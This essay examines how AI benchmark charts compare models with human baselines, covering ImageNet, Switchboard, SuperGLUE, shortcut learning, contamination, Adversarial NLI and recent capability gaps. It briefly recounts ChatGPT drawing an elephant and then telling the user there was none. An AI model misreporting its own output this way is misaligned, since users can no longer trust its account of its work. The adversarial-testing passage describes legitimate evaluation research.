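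Both sides can explain the WeirdML result, so it doesn't settle the matter. Epoch's researchers suggest that AI companies had not trained models for the test's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark, so joining older tests to newer ones can't have created a bend in its trend. A long-running set of tests outside mathematics and programming would help to decide between these explanations. For now, a real speed-up in those two areas in 2024 seems more likely than not, but the figure of "nearly double" is much less certain.

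This objection applies more strongly to the OWID chart than to the index, because the chart scales each benchmark separately and has no way of linking one to another. The objection doesn't affect the dates on which the chart's curves cross the zero line, since those dates don't depend on a unit of ability. But the time from a benchmark's release to its crossing date still depends on when researchers released it and how hard they made it for the systems that existed then.

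## Does passing the human line mean human-level ability?

The date on which a curve crosses the zero line also depends on how well the people tested on that benchmark performed. Contextual AI set every human score to zero without explaining how the scores had been obtained. In the studies behind three of the benchmarks, the people tested ranged from one well-practised person to crowdworkers earning a few dollars an hour.

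### Who set the zero line

In the ImageNet contest, a system is given a photograph and gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories it belongs to. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports how two people did at the same task. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of them wrong. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about half the time because they had overlooked the right category in the long list. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, did worse than the first person on the same images, with 6.8% wrong, but had less than half the second person's error rate, with 5.8% wrong.

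The 5.1% became the human score to beat. Five months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a system with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below 5.1%. The system beat one person by 0.16 percentage points, but with 1,500 images, chance alone could move that person's score by about 1.1 points in either direction. Two people working together might have done much better. Of the 204 images that two people had each labelled, there were only five, or about 2.4%, that both got wrong.

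People and machines also failed on different images. Over a third of the first person's mistakes, but only 7% of GoogLeNet's, came from confusing similar categories, such as related animals. The collection included more than 120 kinds of dog. GoogLeNet had trouble with thin objects, colour filters and drawings, which gave the person little trouble. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

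Two companies measured human performance on Switchboard, a benchmark of transcribed telephone conversations, and got different answers. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, which Microsoft's team traced to a "personal communication". In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the rate by adding the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm without telling the transcribers. One person typed out each recording and another corrected it. Together they got 5.9% of the words wrong, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's system.

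Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM thought Microsoft's human error rate of 5.9% seemed high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, they had three transcribers, chosen for their good past work, listen to each recording three or four times. A senior transcriber then checked the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1%. IBM's system, at 5.5%, was therefore better than humans by Microsoft's measurement but worse by IBM's.

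| Transcript | Errors on Switchboard | Errors on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best human transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's method was more favourable to the human transcribers. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, and that IBM used the lowest of their error rates. Before the senior transcriber's check, two of the three transcribers had error rates of 6.1% and 5.7%, both worse than IBM's system. In August 2017 Microsoft's next system reached 5.1%, level with IBM's best transcriber. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, accepted that human performance "falls within a range depending on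 the level of effort expended". On Switchboard, the choice of human baseline changes the date when AI crosses the human line by about ten months, which is not much on a chart that covers 25 years.

The choice of recordings matters more. The chart includes Switchboard, a test of conversations between strangers on a set topic. It leaves out CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber was much more accurate than its system, and Saon and colleagues called human parity "a distant dream". They also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the recordings used to train the systems.

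In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined the human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD. On six of SuperGLUE's ten parts (counting two diagnostic sets), people answered 100 randomly chosen questions while systems answered the whole test. On one of these, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0 and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. A score from 100 questions is uncertain by about six points either way, so the system's lead could be due to chance in which questions people were given.

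Conditions for the human test-takers varied widely. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE reading task to $23.75 on others. Workers on SQuAD 1.1 were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. One worker's answer then counted as the human one and was marked against the other workers' answers, so a person could lose a point by choosing a slightly longer phrase than another worker. AI systems beat this human score by 8.3 points.

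Some of the official answers are also wrong. One SuperGLUE passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key says that washing your hair with shower gel is bad. On another question, the key marks "mass of the object" correct and "the object's mass" wrong. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may learn patterns that predict even the wrong answers.

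An AI system can score above the zero line on a test even if people still do better on some of its tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, reported that a Microsoft system led SuperGLUE with a score of 90.3, compared with 89.8 for humans, but noted that this was only an average. In results that Declerck and colleagues collected two years later, people still did better on four of SuperGLUE's ten parts.

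Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance in language, but that without fairer comparisons "we cannot even claim the opposite". That seems right, because the human baselines contain errors in both directions. Tired, badly paid crowdworkers make the human score too low, but the ImageNet figure comes from someone who had trained for the test, and most people would do worse.

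They recommended that researchers publish who took the test, how much training and pay they got, and how their answers became one score. Some of this has since entered a formal standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. For a human baseline, they should give:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
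- the human scores, and any differences between the test people took and the one the AI took
- the conditions of the test, including what resources people could use

Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard. It found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The standard covers one specialised kind of test, and it came too late for any benchmark on the chart.

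### What the tests measure

Even a perfect human baseline would show only whether AI systems or people do better on a particular test. The interactive chart can be read more broadly because Our World in Data replaced the benchmarks' names with names of abilities. BIG-Bench Hard became "Complex reasoning", SuperGLUE became "Nuanced language interpretation", and HellaSwag, in which a system picks the likely continuation of a scene, became "Predictive reasoning". MNIST, which contains only handwritten digits, became "Handwriting recognition".

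OWID's staff say they chose each label after reviewing what the benchmark focuses on. They write that BIG-Bench Hard requires "creative thinking" and that SuperGLUE's tasks require "deep understanding". Those are claims about how a person would solve the problems, and a machine may solve them differently. BIG-Bench Hard's makers picked its tasks because earlier models had done badly on them, which doesn't make them a balanced sample of reasoning. The labels are still useful, because few readers would know what "BBH" meant. Some are more careful, such as "General knowledge tests" for MMLU, and the chart's title begins with "Test scores".

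The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised this kind of labelling in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024). She was responding to a headline in the journal *Nature* about Stanford's 2024 AI Index, which has a similar chart, rather than to OWID. She argued that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at that ability. She calls such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a test's designers hope it measures.

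Mitchell gives four reasons why a high score can mislead. A system may have seen the test questions during training, or it may have seen enough similar ones to reuse their patterns. It may rely on accidental clues to the answers. Its score also may not predict how well it works in the real world, even if the same score would do so for a person.

Accidental clues, or shortcuts, are easiest to see in tests of inference. A system is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. This should be impossible without the first sentence. Declerck and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Poliak and colleagues hid the first sentence from their models. On several datasets, the models still did better than if they had always given the most common answer. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences had left clues. Many, for instance,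 had used a negative word when asked for a contradiction, so a model could learn that "not" or "nobody" usually meant "contradiction". Other researchers built examples in which such clues pointed to the wrong answer, and BERT's accuracy on them fell to chance or below.

Contamination means that test material has got into the training data. Patrick Lewis and colleagues studied a version of this in 2021, which Declerck and colleagues also describe. They tested how well BART, a language model, could answer factual questions from memory, using a set called WebQuestions. It got 76% right where the test overlapped with its training examples, but less than 2% where neither the question nor the answer appeared in them. This is an extreme case, and part of the drop is unsurprising because a model can't recall a fact it was never trained on. But readers could have learned very little about its performance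 on either kind of question from a single average over both.

Contamination probably does not explain most of the high scores on the chart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly half were saturated. Benchmarks put together by experts resisted saturation better, but keeping the test questions private made no clear difference. If leaked questions were the main cause of high scores, the private benchmarks should have resisted saturation better than the public ones.

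Scores could also fall sharply when people wrote examples to fool the models. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI, the two standard inference datasets, scored at most 50% on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. MNLI is also one of GLUE's nine tasks, so it contributes to a curve on the chart. In each round, as Kiela and colleagues describe, a worker saw a passage and a required answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit that answer and fool a model. The first round used a version of BERT trained on the two standard datasets. The later rounds used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, trained on those datasets as well as the examples that had fooled earlier models.

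Low scores are partly built into such a test, because its creators kept the examples that models got wrong. Kiela and colleagues report that in the later rounds, fewer than one in ten attempts to fool the models produced a confirmed error, yet the same models failed half of the final test. The 50% score therefore reflects their worst cases, while the 90% on SNLI and MNLI reflects ordinary ones. Still, other people had checked the examples and found them answerable, and different models scored about equally badly, which suggests that the models of the time shared a weakness.

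Contextual AI wrote in 2023 that the adversarial datasets from Dynabench remained "far from solved", but the models in the experiment, BERT and RoBERTa, date from 2018 and 2019. Their scores don't show how well the models of 2026 understand language.

### What AI can do now

The critics were right that the scores did not prove human-level ability, but most of them said little about where AI was heading. Kiela and colleagues wanted better tests partly because they hoped for "even faster progress", and Mitchell called the progress up to 2024 "astounding".

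Some examples of failure also went out of date quickly. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation at Princeton, Mitchell and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed one of her examples, in which ChatGPT was asked to draw a room without an elephant, drew one with an elephant and told her there was none. Narayanan said that products released in the previous week or so seemed to have fixed this, and Mitchell replied that she had to update her talk every three days. She also compared the heavy spending on AI, with little profit so far, to the conditions before past "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, but said she did not know where it was all going. The weaknesses of 2021 to 2024 turned out not to be a sign that progress would soon stall.

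Models now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and they prove new results in research mathematics. This is better evidence of ability than a score above the zero line. A model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly without having the ability being tested, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how the model found it. The same is largely true of a working program, if it is checked thoroughly.

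Many other kinds of work have no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence includes an experiment in which leading AI agents did research and wrote papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the experiment as models improve.

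METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely cause is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use when a computer can't check success.

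Scores also appear to overstate what models do in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared two estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, one based on benchmark scores and the other on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because tidy test problems are hard to compare with messy office work, and the benchmark-based figures are extrapolations. But measurement problems alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

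The newsletter Understanding AI points out that there is no good way to measure AI on tasks lasting weeks or months, partly because employers struggle to judge human workers on the same tasks. A human baseline for such open-ended work would first require agreement on what counts as doing it well. ImageNet and SuperGLUE had answer keys that defined this in advance, though some of the answers were wrong.
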